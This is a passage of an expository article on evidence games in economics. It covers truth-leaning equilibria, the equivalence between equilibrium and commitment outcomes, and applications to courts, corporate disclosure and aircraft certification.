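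In the earlier example with four projects, managers who know of no successes and two or more failures report no failures about 82% of the time and one failure about 18% of the time. Managers who know of no successes and exactly one failure report it, whereas Shin assumes they hide it. Hiding it would leave them no worse off.

The rule's price predictions agree with Shin's, but its predictions of what managers say are more doubtful because they depend on how people behave when nothing is at stake.

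### Are the two premises reasonable?

Hart and colleagues give several reasons for favouring the whole truth. One is that "the truth is after all a focal point", an option that stands out, so people expect each other to choose it unless they have a reason not to. They quote Mark Twain's advice to tell the truth when in doubt.

One could reply that leaving out bad news can be a focal point too. Hart and colleagues themselves point out that few job applicants enclose their rejection letters. The managers in Shin's model withhold bad news in much the same way, and Shin defends that equilibrium as the simple and intuitive one.

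The rule is consistent with much of this, since it doesn't require most people to be candid. In the professor's example, it predicts that nobody encloses a rejection letter. Jiang points out that the rule only breaks ties when the whole truth is already optimal, and that someone who hides something need not hide as little as possible. In Shin's model, managers couldn't always hide as little as possible. If every manager with two or more failures admitted to one, that report would earn only 2.69 and reporting nothing would earn 5.06, so they would all want to switch.

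A more direct defence of the bonus is that people may prefer the truth when lying by omission gains them nothing. This preference is lexicographic, so the sender always takes the higher reward, and honesty matters only when rewards are equal. Hart and colleagues, in the 2015 version of their paper, mention the sense of well-being that psychologists associate with telling the truth. Twain gives another reason, that a truthful person has nothing to remember. Someone who tells part of the truth has to keep track of what he left out. These are much weaker assumptions than a real aversion to lying, which would change what people do even when hiding something brings a higher reward.

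A small disadvantage to showing evidence, such as the effort of finding an acceptance letter, doesn't undo the effect of the bonus if it is the same for every sender who shows that evidence. The good and mixed professors would both have to find the letter, so the effort doesn't affect which of them is keener to show it. The argument for face-value beliefs requires only that a message be slightly more attractive to the sender for whom it is the whole truth than to one who is using it to hide something. It would fail if, say, the mixed professor enjoyed fooling the dean more than the good professor enjoyed being candid.

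The minimum probability of disclosing the whole truth is harder to defend. Hart and colleagues suggest that it could come from slips of the tongue or pen, documents attached by mistake, and evidence that surfaces unexpectedly. It isn't clear why such accidents would reveal the whole truth rather than part of it. Hart and colleagues allow for accidental partial disclosures, but require them to become vanishingly rare relative to accidental full ones. Jiang's courtroom example shows how much the outcome depends on which evidence the mistakes favour. The prosecutor's slips there favour weak evidence, which sustains an equilibrium in which nobody discloses anything.

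Leaks don't obviously have the required effect. Suppose that every professor intends to stay silent, but each document leaks independently with the same small probability. The acceptance letter is then almost equally likely to leak alone whether the professor has only that letter or both letters. On seeing it alone, the dean keeps roughly the original odds and pays about 90, which is still enough to break the uninformative equilibrium.

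A tiny bonus changes nothing in the example with types worth 0, 3, 10 and 11, because the leaked documents yield about 5 and 5.5 and everyone still prefers silence, which yields 6. D1 can't help either, because the leaks put every message on path. Accidental leaks of this kind therefore support the belief that Hart and colleagues reject, rather than the face-value belief they need.

A better justification, also in the 2015 version by Hart and colleagues, is that a few senders are honest rather than strategic and reveal everything. If every type includes some honest senders, a message that no strategic sender uses can come only from an honest sender for whom it is the whole truth, so the receiver should hold the face-value belief. In the four-type example, it takes few honest senders to outweigh the leaks. If they are more than about one-fifth as common as leaks of a given document, the document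 held by the type worth 11 earns more than 6, and the silent equilibrium fails.

The selected outcome also has support that doesn't depend on either premise. Gieczewski and Titova prove that every truth-leaning equilibrium outcome in an evidence game is also the outcome of a coalition-proof equilibrium. Coalition-proofness depends on whether a group of types could gain by announcing a joint deviation, and it gives the whole truth no special advantage.

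## Why commitment adds nothing in an evidence game

So far the receiver has seen the sender's message and then chosen the reward that suited her best. With commitment, she instead announces a binding reward for every message before the sender speaks. Economists call such a policy a mechanism, and the optimal mechanism is the one that gives her the highest expected payoff.

Commitment can't hurt the principal, because she can always announce the rewards she would have chosen anyway. It often helps her, but Hart and colleagues prove that in an evidence game she does no better with it than in a truth-leaning equilibrium.

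### What a binding promise can do

Commitment helps when it is useful to promise something one would later prefer not to do. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) gives an abstract example that can be told as a story about grants. A foundation wants to give a full grant to applicants who have no other funding and a half grant to those who have some. Other funding comes with a letter, which the applicant can show or hide, and 60% of applicants have one. The foundation gains 1 if an applicant gets the right grant, loses 1 if he gets the wrong one, and gains nothing if it turns him away.

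Suppose the foundation announces that anyone without a letter will get nothing. Everyone who has a letter then shows it, since half a grant is better than none, and the foundation's expected payoff is 0.6. But the foundation then knows that an applicant without a letter has no other funding, and it would now like to give that applicant a full grant. If applicants expect it to relent, those with letters start hiding them. Without commitment, the foundation gets only 0.2 in equilibrium, which is what it would get by giving everyone half a grant.

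The dean could try something similar with the professor who has bad evidence. In the original example with three types, she pays him 50 if he shows no evidence, so he hides his rejection letter. If she promised 55 for a rejection letter, he would show it and she would learn that he is worth 30. But her promise would prevent her from using that information to set his salary. She would have to pay him 55, which is further from 30 than the 50 she pays him now.

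### The receiver's problem

To see whether some cleverer promise could work, we need to know which rewards a promise can bring about. Write π(*t*) for the reward that type *t* ends up with. Under any announced policy, each type sends whichever of its messages pays most. If *t* can imitate *s*, then *t* can send everything that *s* can send, because imitation is transitive. So *t* gets at least as much as *s*:

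π(*t*) ≥ π(*s*) whenever *t* can imitate *s*.

These inequalities, called incentive constraints, are the only restriction on the rewards. If a list of rewards satisfies all of them, the receiver can give the reward π(*t*) for message *t*, and no type can do better than to tell the whole truth. She therefore maximises Σ *p*(*t*)*h*ₜ(π(*t*)) subject to the constraints, where *p*(*t*) is the probability of type *t* and *h*ₜ(*x*) is her payoff from giving that type the reward *x*.

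In the example with four types of professor, the dean would like to pay each type his value, but the constraints rule this out. The mixed professor can imitate all the others, so he must earn at least as much as any of them, and the professor with bad evidence must earn at least as much as the one with none.

The argument that she can consider only policies under which everyone tells the truth is a version of the revelation principle, a standard result for settings where anyone can say anything. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the principle still holds if the available messages depend on the sender's type. Their answer, as Hart and colleagues report it, is that if every type can tell the whole truth, the principle holds for all payoff functions exactly when imitation is transitive. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and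 Mechanism Design*, argue that real evidence commonly meets this condition. It is enough that people can present any combination of the documents they have.

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, retells an example from Green and Laffont in which the receiver can get the outcome she wants only if one type lies. Of the three types, A can pass for B and B can pass for C, but A can't pass for C. All three prefer a high reward to a low one, and the receiver wants to give A the low reward and the others the high one. She can do this by giving the high reward only for C's message, which B will send and A cannot. If she wanted B to tell the truth, she would have to give the high reward for B's message too, and A would then send it. In an evidence game, A could also pass for C, so no policy could give A less than C.

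### Earlier results on persuasion

Economists had already found settings where the listener gains nothing from being able to commit to a rule. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a listener who must accept or reject a speaker's request and can check only one of two facts. For example, an employer may have time to interview only one of a job applicant's two previous employers. The best rule may require her to toss a coin to decide which one to interview. They prove that the best rule is credible, meaning that the speaker has an optimal strategy that makes it optimal for the listener to follow the rule even if nothing binds her to it.

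Their 2006 paper lets the speaker choose which evidence to present. In one example, a television producer wants a guest with strong political views, whatever they are. A candidate is a hawk with probability 20%, a dove with probability 20%, a pretender who can talk like either with probability 30%, and ignorant with probability 30%. Hawks and doves can make only their own kind of statement, ignorant candidates can make none, and anyone can stay silent. The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who makes a statement. She then makes a mistake only with pretenders, so her error rate is 30%.

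Whether she would stick to this rule depends on what the pretenders say. If they all talked like doves, a dovish statement would come from a pretender 60% of the time, and she would rather turn the candidate down. But if half the pretenders talk like doves and half like hawks, each statement comes from a sincere candidate with probability 20/35, or 4/7, and she is happy to invite him. The pretenders don't mind which statement they make, so they may as well split this way.

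Glazer and Rubinstein prove that such a split always exists when the decision is to accept or reject and the number of types is finite. They picture the messages as bridges and the types as crowds that want to cross a river, some welcome on the other side and some not. A guard decides which bridges to open. Suppose an open bridge carries more unwelcome people than welcome ones. If some of the unwelcome people could use another open bridge where welcome people are in the majority, we can move them there. If no more such moves are possible and some bridges still carry an unwelcome majority, the guard could do better by closing those bridges, so the policy wasn't optimal.

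The grant example shows that this can fail with three possible decisions. Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, traces the difference to concavity. Commitment has no value if the listener's utility is a concave function of the speaker's, meaning that each further gain to the speaker adds less to the listener's payoff than the last, or takes more away. With only two decisions this condition always holds, because a straight line can join any two points and counts as concave. The foundation's payoff violates the condition. When an applicant has no other funding, the foundation's payoff goes from 0 to −1 to 1 as the applicant moves from no grant to half a grant to a full grant, and a concave function cannot fall and then rise.

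All of these results show that *some* equilibrium does as well as the best committed rule, but not that people will play it. In another equilibrium of the television example, every candidate stays silent and the producer invites nobody, which raises her error rate to 40%. This equilibrium doesn't require strange beliefs. A candidate who made a hawkish statement would be either a hawk or a pretender, and at the original odds he is a pretender with probability 60%. She would turn him down, so nobody gains by speaking up. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, describe a similar problem in a game based on the 2006 model. In its worst equilibrium, the receiver does no better than if the sender had no evidence to show.

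Truth-leaning can't help the producer, because a pretender cannot tell the whole truth. He can make either statement but not both, so no message identifies him. In an evidence game every type can tell the whole truth, and Hart and colleagues use this to prove a stronger result.

### The equivalence theorem

The theorem is that every evidence game has exactly one truth-leaning equilibrium outcome and exactly one optimal mechanism outcome, and the two are the same. An "outcome" here is the list of rewards the types receive.

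Even with commitment, the receiver can't profitably separate two types that a truth-leaning equilibrium pools. When one type imitates another, the imitator has more evidence and a lower value. To separate them, the receiver would have to reward the imitator more than the type it imitates, but she wants to reward it less.

### Proof for two types

Suppose *t* can imitate *s*, but *s* can't imitate *t*. If *t* is worth at least as much as *s*, the receiver can give each type its value. This satisfies the constraint π(*t*) ≥ π(*s*), and it also happens in a truth-leaning equilibrium.

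Suppose *t* is worth less than *s*, but some plan gives *t* strictly more than *s*. Then either *t* gets more than its value or *s* gets less than its value, since otherwise *t* would get less than *s*. In the first case the receiver can lower the reward of *t* slightly, and in the second she can raise that of *s* slightly. Either change moves a reward closer to the type's value, which raises her payoff by single-peakedness, and a small enough change doesn't break the constraint. So a plan that separates the two types is never optimal.

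The best plan gives both types the same reward, the one that is best for the mixture of the two. Without commitment, the receiver also gives this reward when *t* pretends to be *s*. For the professors with no evidence and with bad evidence, the reward is 50.

### Proof for one pool

The same conclusion holds when many types imitate *s*, provided each of them is worth less than *v*, the pool's best common reward.

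In an optimal plan for the pool, type *s* gets the lowest reward, because every other type can imitate it and so gets at least as much. The receiver could move this reward slightly up or down for all the types that get it without breaking any constraint, so it must already be the receiver's best reward for those types.

These types are the whole pool, except perhaps for some imitators worth less than *v*. By betweenness, removing such imitators can't bring the best reward below *v*, so the lowest reward in the plan is at least *v*. If any imitator gets more than the lowest reward, the receiver would gain by cutting his reward to the lowest one, which is closer to the imitator's value. In an optimal plan, then, everyone in the pool gets the same reward, and the best common reward is *v*.

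For example, suppose that three types are equally likely and worth 60, 20 and 10, and that the types worth 20 and 10 can both imitate the one worth 60. With quadratic loss, the best common reward is 30. If the receiver could drop the type worth 10 from the pool, she would give the other two a reward of 40. But he can imitate the type worth 60, so he would have to get at least 40 as well. Giving all three types 40 would raise her expected squared error from about 467 to about 567.

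### Proof for the whole game

In a truth-leaning equilibrium, every message in use comes from the type for which it is the whole truth, and possibly also from imitators whose value is less than the reward they all receive. (If a type is indifferent, its strategy may need the adjustment described earlier, which doesn't change any reward.) So the senders of each message form a pool of the kind we just considered.

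The receiver's expected payoff from any plan π can be written as a sum over these messages:

Σₛ *P*(*s*) × Σₜ *q*(*t* | *s*)*h*ₜ(π(*t*)),

where *P*(*s*) is the probability that the sender uses message *s* in the equilibrium, and *q*(*t* | *s*) is the probability that someone who sends it is of type *t*. This only regroups the terms of her original payoff. A type that mixes between two messages appears in both pools, with its probability divided between them.

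Within each pool, no plan that satisfies the incentive constraints beats the equilibrium reward. Summing over the pools shows that no such plan beats the equilibrium overall, and any such plan with different rewards does strictly worse in at least one pool. The equilibrium rewards satisfy the constraints, since a type that can imitate another can also send whatever message the other sends, so they are the only optimal rewards. A truth-leaning equilibrium always exists, and because this argument applies to every such equilibrium, they all have the same outcome.

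We can check this with the four types of professor. Those who show the acceptance letter contribute 144 to the dean's expected squared error, and those who stay silent contribute 150, for a total of 294. Under any policy she announces, the mixed professor must earn at least as much as the good one, so the first group contributes at least 144. The professor with bad evidence must also earn at least as much as the one with no evidence, so the second group contributes at least 150.

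The argument also works when a type mixes. In the earlier example with equally likely types worth 0, 3, 10 and 11, the type worth 0 sometimes imitates the type worth 10 and sometimes the type worth 11. The two pools contribute 7.5 and 11 to the expected squared error, and the type worth 3 contributes nothing because it gets its value. The total is 18.5, and no announced policy can lower it. The equilibrium in which everyone gets 6 has an expected squared error of 21.5.

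The proof fails for the uninformative equilibrium among the professors. Everyone stays silent and earns 60, but the good professor is worth 102, so the silent pool contains an imitator worth more than the common reward. A dean who can commit would break up this pool by offering 90 for an acceptance letter and 50 for silence, which satisfies every constraint and roughly halves her expected squared error.

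### What the two sides get

A receiver who can commit could announce the rewards of any Nash equilibrium, so no equilibrium can be better for her than the optimal mechanism. Truth-leaning equilibria match the optimal mechanism, so they are receiver-optimal.

A binding promise can still help the dean a great deal in practice if she and the professors would otherwise settle on the uninformative equilibrium. But it only moves them to an equilibrium they could have played without it. Once they expect to play that equilibrium, she no longer needs to be bound, because she wants to pay 90 and 50 when she sees the messages.

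With quadratic loss, the sender's average reward is the same in every equilibrium, because each message earns the average value of those who send it. A sender who cares only about his average reward therefore has no reason to prefer one equilibrium to another before he learns his type, though he may care a great deal afterward. The receiver prefers the truth-leaning equilibria. Hart and colleagues conclude that no other equilibrium could make either side better off on average without making the other worse off.

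The same reasoning applies to models of corporate disclosure such as Shin's, whose prices match those of a truth-leaning equilibrium. Hart and colleagues infer that markets in these models already separate good firms from bad ones as well as possible, so investors couldn't bring prices closer to values by writing contracts that reward managers for candour. The contracts might have other benefits, such as encouraging managers to run the firm well, but the model takes firms' values as given.

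### The right to silence

Hart and colleagues also apply the theorem to criminal courts. They say that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a defendant's right to remain silent, and that courts interpret it as barring judges and juries from drawing adverse inferences when he refuses to provide information. This rule is a commitment because it binds the court before the defendant decides what to say. In a truth-leaning equilibrium, the court does draw inferences from silence, and no commitment can improve on that equilibrium. Hart and colleagues conclude that the law should allow adverse inferences.

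In the model, a ban on drawing inferences from silence makes the court less accurate, as the numbers from the first professor example illustrate. Suppose the reward is leniency, and a quarter of defendants have evidence in their favour and deserve 90, half have no evidence and deserve 60, and a quarter have incriminating evidence and deserve 30. A court that draws the correct inference gives silent defendants 50, and its expected squared error is 150. If the law makes the court treat silence as uninformative, it gives them the overall average of 60. This is exactly right for defendants with no evidence but 30 too lenient for those hiding incriminating evidence, and the expected squared error rises to 225.

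The theorem still applies if courts should worry more about being too harsh than too lenient, because single-peaked payoffs can penalise errors in one direction more heavily. If the court counts squared errors of harshness ten times as much as squared errors of leniency, its best response to silence rises from 50 to about 58.6, so the inference from silence weakens but doesn't disappear.

The conclusion is more sensitive to how well juries reason. The receiver in the model knows how common each type is and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but a real jury might treat silence as near-proof of guilt. In the example with equal weights, a jury that gives silent defendants less than 40 makes larger errors on average than one that must ignore their silence, so a ban would be an improvement.

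Several other features of a criminal case don't fit the model:

- Every sender in an evidence game wants the highest reward. A defendant who stays silent to protect a relative, or because he fears revenge, may care about something else more than leniency, and commitment can be valuable when senders' preferences differ.
- Hard evidence speaks for itself, and showing it is free. The right to silence also covers answers to questions, and an innocent suspect may reasonably fear that a nervous or confused answer will count against him.
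- The probabilities of the types are fixed. If adverse inferences led the police to put more pressure on suspects, or to look less hard for other evidence, the types themselves would change.
- The reward can take any value on a scale. That is closer to choosing a sentence than to choosing between conviction and acquittal.

So the theorem gives a reason to doubt that the ban helps a rational court sort the guilty from the innocent. It has little bearing on defences of the ban that rest on police conduct or juries' mistakes.

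Hart and colleagues also suggest that the law could strengthen the advantages of telling the truth instead of protecting silence. They cite England's Criminal Justice and Public Order Act of 1994 and quote it as warning suspects that it may harm their defence if they fail to mention, when questioned, something they later rely on in court. They think this may penalize telling only part of the truth, and so give the whole truth an advantage.

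But the warning concerns facts that the defendant wants the court to hear eventually. In the example, any evidence that defendants hide is incriminating, so they would never rely on it in court. The warning may get suspects to present their defence earlier, but it gives them no new reason to reveal evidence against themselves.

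## What the equivalence depends on

The theorem assumes that every type wants a higher reward and can tell the whole truth, that imitation is transitive, and that the receiver's payoff is single-peaked. Hart and colleagues drop each assumption in turn and find a game in which the theorem fails.

The equivalence can fail in two ways. When senders want different things, or the receiver's payoff has two peaks, the receiver can do better with a binding promise than in any equilibrium. When some type can't tell the whole truth, or imitation isn't transitive, the examples still have an equilibrium as good for the receiver as the best promise, but truth-leaning no longer reliably selects it.

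### A professor who doesn't want too high a salary

Suppose there are two equally likely types of professor. One has no evidence, is worth 60 and wants as much money as possible. The other has a rejection letter, is worth 30 and wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because pay above 50 would bring duties he dislikes.

Without commitment, the professor with the letter always hides it. Showing it would earn him 30, which is 20 away from what he wants. Hiding it would earn him between 45 and 60, depending on how often he hides it, and that is never more than 10 away. Both types therefore stay silent and earn 45. The dean is off by 15 for each type, so her expected squared error is 225.

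Now suppose the dean promises 30 for a rejection letter and 75 for silence. A salary of 75 is 25 away from 50 and a salary of 30 is only 20 away, so the professor with the letter prefers to show it and take 30. The dean pays him his value and overpays the other type by 15, which halves her expected squared error to 112.5.

The dean can do better still with two salaries equally far from 50, if he shows the letter when indifferent. Hart and colleagues give 30 and 70, or 40 and 60, as optimal policies. Both are optimal if she minimises her average absolute error, which is 5 in each case. If she minimises squared error, both policies give an average of 50, while 35 and 65 give 25, the lowest possible.

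The high salary for silence works because it deters one type and appeals to the other. Like the foundation in the grant example, the dean has to be bound by her promise, because once she learns from a professor's silence that he is worth 60, she would rather pay him 60 than 75. In an evidence game, however, overpaying for a message can't deter anyone from sending it.

### A receiver with two peaks

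Commitment can also help when the receiver would rather give a type either a high or a low reward than something in between. Another of Hart and colleagues' examples has two equally likely types, one with a document that it can hide and one without. The receiver's payoffs are as follows, with straight lines between the points.

| Reward | Payoff from the type with a document | Payoff from the type without | Average |
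|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The receiver's best promise is a reward of 1 for the document and 0 for silence. The type with the document shows it, and the receiver's expected payoff is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

The receiver can't do this without commitment. The type without a document has to stay silent, so at least half of all silent senders are of that type. With those odds, her best reward for silence is always 2. The type with a document then hides it. Every equilibrium gives both types 2 and the receiver only 0.5.

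The proof for two types fails at the step where the receiver improves a separating plan by moving a type's reward slightly towards its value. Here the type without a document has a value of 2 and gets a reward of 0, but raising that reward slightly would lower the receiver's payoff.

Commitment can help the receiver even when betweenness holds. In the example, the best reward for any mixture of the two types lies between 1 and 2, as betweenness requires, yet commitment doubles her payoff. The theorem needs her payoff to rise all the way to its peak. The foundation's payoff in the earlier grant example doesn't do this either, since the foundation would rather give an applicant without other funding a full grant or nothing than half a grant.

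### Promising a lottery

So far, each message has earned a fixed reward. A receiver who can commit might also promise a lottery.

Suppose applicants care only about the expected size of their grant. The foundation could offer half a grant to anyone who shows a letter about other funding, and toss a coin between a full grant and nothing for anyone who doesn't. Applicants with letters are indifferent between showing and hiding them, so they are willing to show them. If they do, the foundation gains 1 from each of them and an average of 0.5 from each of the others. Its expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 from the best promise without a lottery.

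The coin toss helps because the foundation likes it better than a sure half grant for one type of applicant and worse for the other. In the 2015 version of their paper, Hart and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, for every expected utility the sender might get, the receiver has the same favourite lottery (or sure reward) whatever the sender's type. Results similar to the original theorem then hold with lotteries. The companion paper *Evidence Games with Randomized Rewards* (2016) covers this subject.

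The condition always holds when there are only two possible rewards, because only one lottery between them gives any particular expected reward. It also holds when all the receiver's payoffs are concave, since she then prefers a sure reward to any lottery with the same average. Quadratic loss is concave, so the dean gains nothing from using lotteries when every professor cares only about his expected salary.

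Single-peakedness doesn't guarantee as much. Hart and colleagues point out that the payoffs −(*x*³ − 1)² and −*x*⁶ are single-peaked for every belief, although the first is not concave. Suppose these are the receiver's payoffs from two equally likely types, worth 1 and 0, and the type worth 0 can imitate the other. With fixed rewards, her best choice is to give both about 0.79, and her expected loss is 0.25.

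The receiver could promise the type worth 0 a sure reward of 0.7, and the type worth 1 a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise nothing. If senders care only about the expected reward, the type worth 0 gains nothing by imitating the other, and the receiver's expected loss falls to about 0.21. So commitment can be valuable even in an evidence game if the receiver can commit to lotteries.

### When truth-leaning fails to select the best equilibrium

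The next two examples both have three equally likely types, worth 0, 2 and 4, and a receiver with quadratic loss.

In the first, some type can't tell the whole truth. One can think of the types worth 0 and 2 as having one document each, and the type worth 4 as having both but time to show only one. The receiver does best when the type worth 4 shows the same document as the type worth 2. The rewards are then 0, 3 and 3, and the expected squared error is 2/3. This is an equilibrium, and no promise improves on it.

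In another equilibrium, the type worth 4 shows the same document as the type worth 0. Both documents then earn 2, so the type worth 4 has no reason to switch, and the expected squared error is 8/3. Truth-leaning can't rule this out. The types worth 0 and 2 have only one message each, and the type worth 4 can't tell the whole truth, so a bonus for doing so doesn't affect its choice. If the type worth 4 had time to show both documents, every type would tell the whole truth and earn its value.

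Transitivity fails in the second example. Every type can tell the whole truth, the type worth 4 can also pass for the type worth 2, and the type worth 0 can pass for the type worth 4. But the type worth 0 can't pass for the type worth 2. The receiver does best by promising 3 for the message of the type worth 2 and 0 for anything else. The type worth 4 then passes for the type worth 2, so the types worth 0, 2 and 4 again get 0, 3 and 3.

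This outcome cannot satisfy both working conditions for truth-leaning. The type worth 0 would earn nothing whatever it did, so it would tell the truth. Nobody would then send the message of the type worth 4, so the receiver would take that message at face value and reward it with 4. The types worth 0 and 4 would both switch to that message. In the only outcome that satisfies both conditions, the type worth 4 tells the truth and the type worth 0 imitates it, so everyone earns 2. The receiver's expected squared error is four times as large as under the best promise.

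Both outcomes survive if one uses the perturbed games directly. Suppose the bonus and the minimum probability are both *ε*. The type worth 4 can imitate the type worth 2 except when it has to tell the truth, while the type worth 0 imitates the type worth 4 almost all the time. The message of the type worth 4 then earns 4*ε*, more than the bonus the type worth 0 would get for honesty. So the two definitions of truth-leaning, which lead to the same outcome in an evidence game, are no longer equivalent.

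The earlier argument for face-value beliefs relied on transitivity. When a type abandons its own message for a better one, transitivity ensures that any type able to imitate it can send the better message too, but here the type worth 0 can't.

Smoothness is the only assumption the theorem doesn't need. Hart and colleagues give an example with two equally likely types, worth 1 and 2, where a kink in the receiver's payoff makes 1 the best common reward. The type worth 1 can imitate the type worth 2 but is indifferent between doing so and telling the truth. If it told the truth, the reward for the type worth 2 would jump to 2, and the type worth 1 would want to imitate again. No equilibrium satisfies both working conditions, but the perturbed games still lead to a reward of 1 for both types, which is also the best the receiver can do with commitment.

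### Several senders

*Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) extends the comparison to a receiver who faces several senders. In one example, a dean has a single job slot to give to one of several departments. Each department wants the slot and has private information about the person it would hire.

Their theorem requires the following:

- There are finitely many actions and types, and the senders' types are statistically independent.
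- Each sender *i* has a function *u*ᵢ(*a*) of the receiver's action *a*. Some of the sender's types may want it to be as high as possible and others as low as possible, but no other differences in preference are allowed. They call this simple type dependence.
- The receiver's payoff is *u*₀(*a*) + Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*)*v*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), where *v*ᵢ depends only on sender *i*'s type.
- Evidence is truthful, and each sender can present everything he has.

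The theorem shows that some optimal mechanism uses no lotteries and gives each sender a reason to be completely open, whatever the other senders' types and reports. It also shows that some perfect Bayesian equilibrium without commitment has the same outcome. Each sender's strategy in that equilibrium is also optimal whatever the others do, so it wouldn't matter if they spoke one after another.

The equilibrium comes from separate games between the receiver and each sender, in which the receiver tries to guess *v*ᵢ with quadratic loss. She then combines her guesses and chooses the best action. The game with a given sender is in effect an evidence game if all of that sender's types want a high guess.

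For example, suppose department A's candidate has the same possible values and evidence as the professor in the first example. If A shows nothing, the dean values its candidate at 50. Department B has a 50% chance of having no evidence, in which case its candidate is worth 50. It has a 25% chance of having good evidence (worth 70) and a 25% chance of having bad evidence (worth 20). If B shows nothing, the dean values its candidate at (50% × 50 + 25% × 20)/75% = 40. A therefore gets the slot unless B proves a value of 70 and A shows nothing.

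As with the professor's salary, the dean gains nothing by rewarding A for admitting that its candidate is worth 30. The reward would have to be a better chance of the slot, but she wants to give A a worse one.

Simple type dependence is looser than Hart and colleagues' assumption that everyone wants more. It allows a professor who wants the lowest possible salary, but not one who wants exactly 50. The proof relies on all of a sender's types being indifferent between the same options, which lets the receiver replace two such options with their average without changing anyone's incentives. The professor who wants 50 is indifferent between 40 and 60 while the other type is not, and the dean exploited this difference by promising 40 and 60.

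The equivalence also depends on the departments' information being independent. If two departments' information were correlated, the dean could use one's report to check the other's, and each department's best strategy would depend on what it expected the other to report.

The theorem is weaker than Hart and colleagues' in one respect. The separate games can have several equilibria, and the theorem guarantees only that the best combination of equilibria matches commitment, not that the senders and the receiver will play it.

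### Which real settings fit

Corporate disclosure fits the assumptions fairly well when managers want a high share price, can publish as much verified information as they like, and face investors who price the firm at its expected value. Ben-Porath and colleagues' example with several senders, in which a state chooses where to build a hospital, also fits. Every city wants the hospital, and each may be able to document its local needs.

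Settings often fail to fit because they limit how much evidence a sender can show. A job applicant with ten strong references may be allowed to send only two, and a candidate in a short interview may have time for only one example. The limit does no harm if no one has more evidence than it allows. Otherwise, the senders with the most evidence are in the same position as the type with two documents and time to show only one.

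Imitation may fail to be transitive when people can exaggerate only slightly. Someone who scored 60 might pass for 65, and someone who scored 65 might pass for 70, but nobody would believe that the person who scored 60 had scored 70.

Some senders also don't want the reward to be too high. An employee who hopes for a moderately demanding job may hide evidence of talent as well as evidence of weakness. Ben-Porath and colleagues' result covers an employee who only wants to avoid a particular task, because he has just two outcomes to compare. It does not cover one who wants something in the middle. Decisions with only a few possible rewards, such as whether to grant a loan, raise a separate problem for truth-leaning even when all senders want the same thing.

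Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, contrasts the usual assumption that the receiver gets evidence for free with settings where the receiver has to pay for it. A tax authority, for instance, has to pay for audits. If the threat of an audit makes everyone report honestly, an audit only confirms what the authority already believes, and it would rather save the money. Taxpayers who expect this have a reason to cheat, so a binding promise to audit can be valuable. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the best rules for allocating a good can look much the same whether the receiver pays to check claims or the senders supply evidence, but they caution that the result about commitment need not carry over.

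Hart and colleagues suggest medicine as another application. Doctors and hospitals often earn more by overtreating patients, and paying them for evidence might reduce this. Doctors who want higher fees and keep verifiable records resemble senders in an evidence game. But the model assumes that each sender's evidence is fixed, and a doctor can create more by ordering another test.

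## Yes-or-no decisions, where truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist

The dean can respond to slightly better evidence with a slightly higher salary, but many receivers have only a few options. A jury convicts or acquits, a bank grants or refuses a loan, and a rating agency chooses from a short list of grades. A sender who improves such a receiver's opinion of him gains nothing if the improvement is too small to change her decision.

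Truth-leaning breaks ties in favour of the whole truth. This changes nobody's reward when the reward rises smoothly with the receiver's opinion, but with a yes-or-no decision, ties are common and breaking one can reverse the decision. Jiang's paper on finite evidence games shows that there may then be no equilibrium that satisfies both working conditions of truth-leaning: a type tells the whole truth whenever that is among its best messages, and the receiver takes unused messages at face value.

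### Certifying an aircraft

Jiang's example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that must certify every new aircraft design and relies heavily on the manufacturer's own test results. Jiang mentions the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software caused two fatal crashes within two years of its first commercial flights. Boeing allegedly did not give the FAA documents describing changes to the flight-control system.

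In the example, a design is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad design produces bad evidence with probability 2/3, such as a mechanical failure during a test flight, and a good design never does. The manufacturer can show bad evidence or hide it, but it can't prove that it has none. Its payoff is 1 if the FAA approves the design and 0 otherwise.

The FAA gains 1 from approving a good design, loses 2 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting either. If it thinks a design is good with probability μ, its expected payoff from approving it is μ − 2(1 − μ) = 3μ − 2. It therefore approves if μ is above 2/3, rejects if μ is below 2/3, and is indifferent at 2/3.

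The FAA always rejects a design when it sees bad evidence, so the only open question is what it does when the manufacturer shows nothing. Let *p* be the probability that a manufacturer with bad evidence hides it. Good designs without evidence have probability 1/2, bad designs without evidence have probability 1/6, and bad designs with hidden evidence have probability *p*/3. After silence, the FAA's belief that the design is good is therefore

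(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/6 + *p*/3) = 3/(4 + 2*p*).

This falls from 3/4 when manufacturers hide nothing to 1/2 when they hide everything, and it equals 2/3 when *p* is 1/4.

If *p* were below 1/4, the FAA would approve silent manufacturers' designs. Every manufacturer with bad evidence would then hide it, making *p* equal to 1. So *p* is at least 1/4 in every equilibrium, and the FAA rejects every design. At exactly 1/4 the FAA is indifferent, but if it approved even a few designs after silence, all manufacturers with bad evidence would hide it. A manufacturer with bad evidence is rejected whether or not it hides the evidence, so it is willing to hide it with any probability. Every *p* from 1/4 to 1 therefore gives an equilibrium.

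None of these equilibria satisfies both conditions. Showing bad evidence earns the manufacturer 0, the same as hiding it, so the first condition requires the manufacturer to always show it. But if it did, the FAA's belief after silence would be 3/4 and the FAA would approve, so the manufacturer would have a reason to hide the evidence.

With the same evidence, a truth-leaning equilibrium does exist if the receiver chooses from a continuous scale. Suppose the FAA gives each design a score, with quadratic loss, and good designs deserve 1 and bad ones 0. Manufacturers always hide bad evidence, because they score 1/2 by staying silent and 0 by disclosing it. There is no tie, and both conditions hold.

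No equilibrium satisfies both conditions in the earlier kinked-payoff example from Hart and colleagues for a similar reason. The receiver's best reward in that example is 1 whenever her belief puts at least half the weight on the lower type, so some changes in her belief don't affect the reward, while most changes don't affect it when the decision is yes-or-no.

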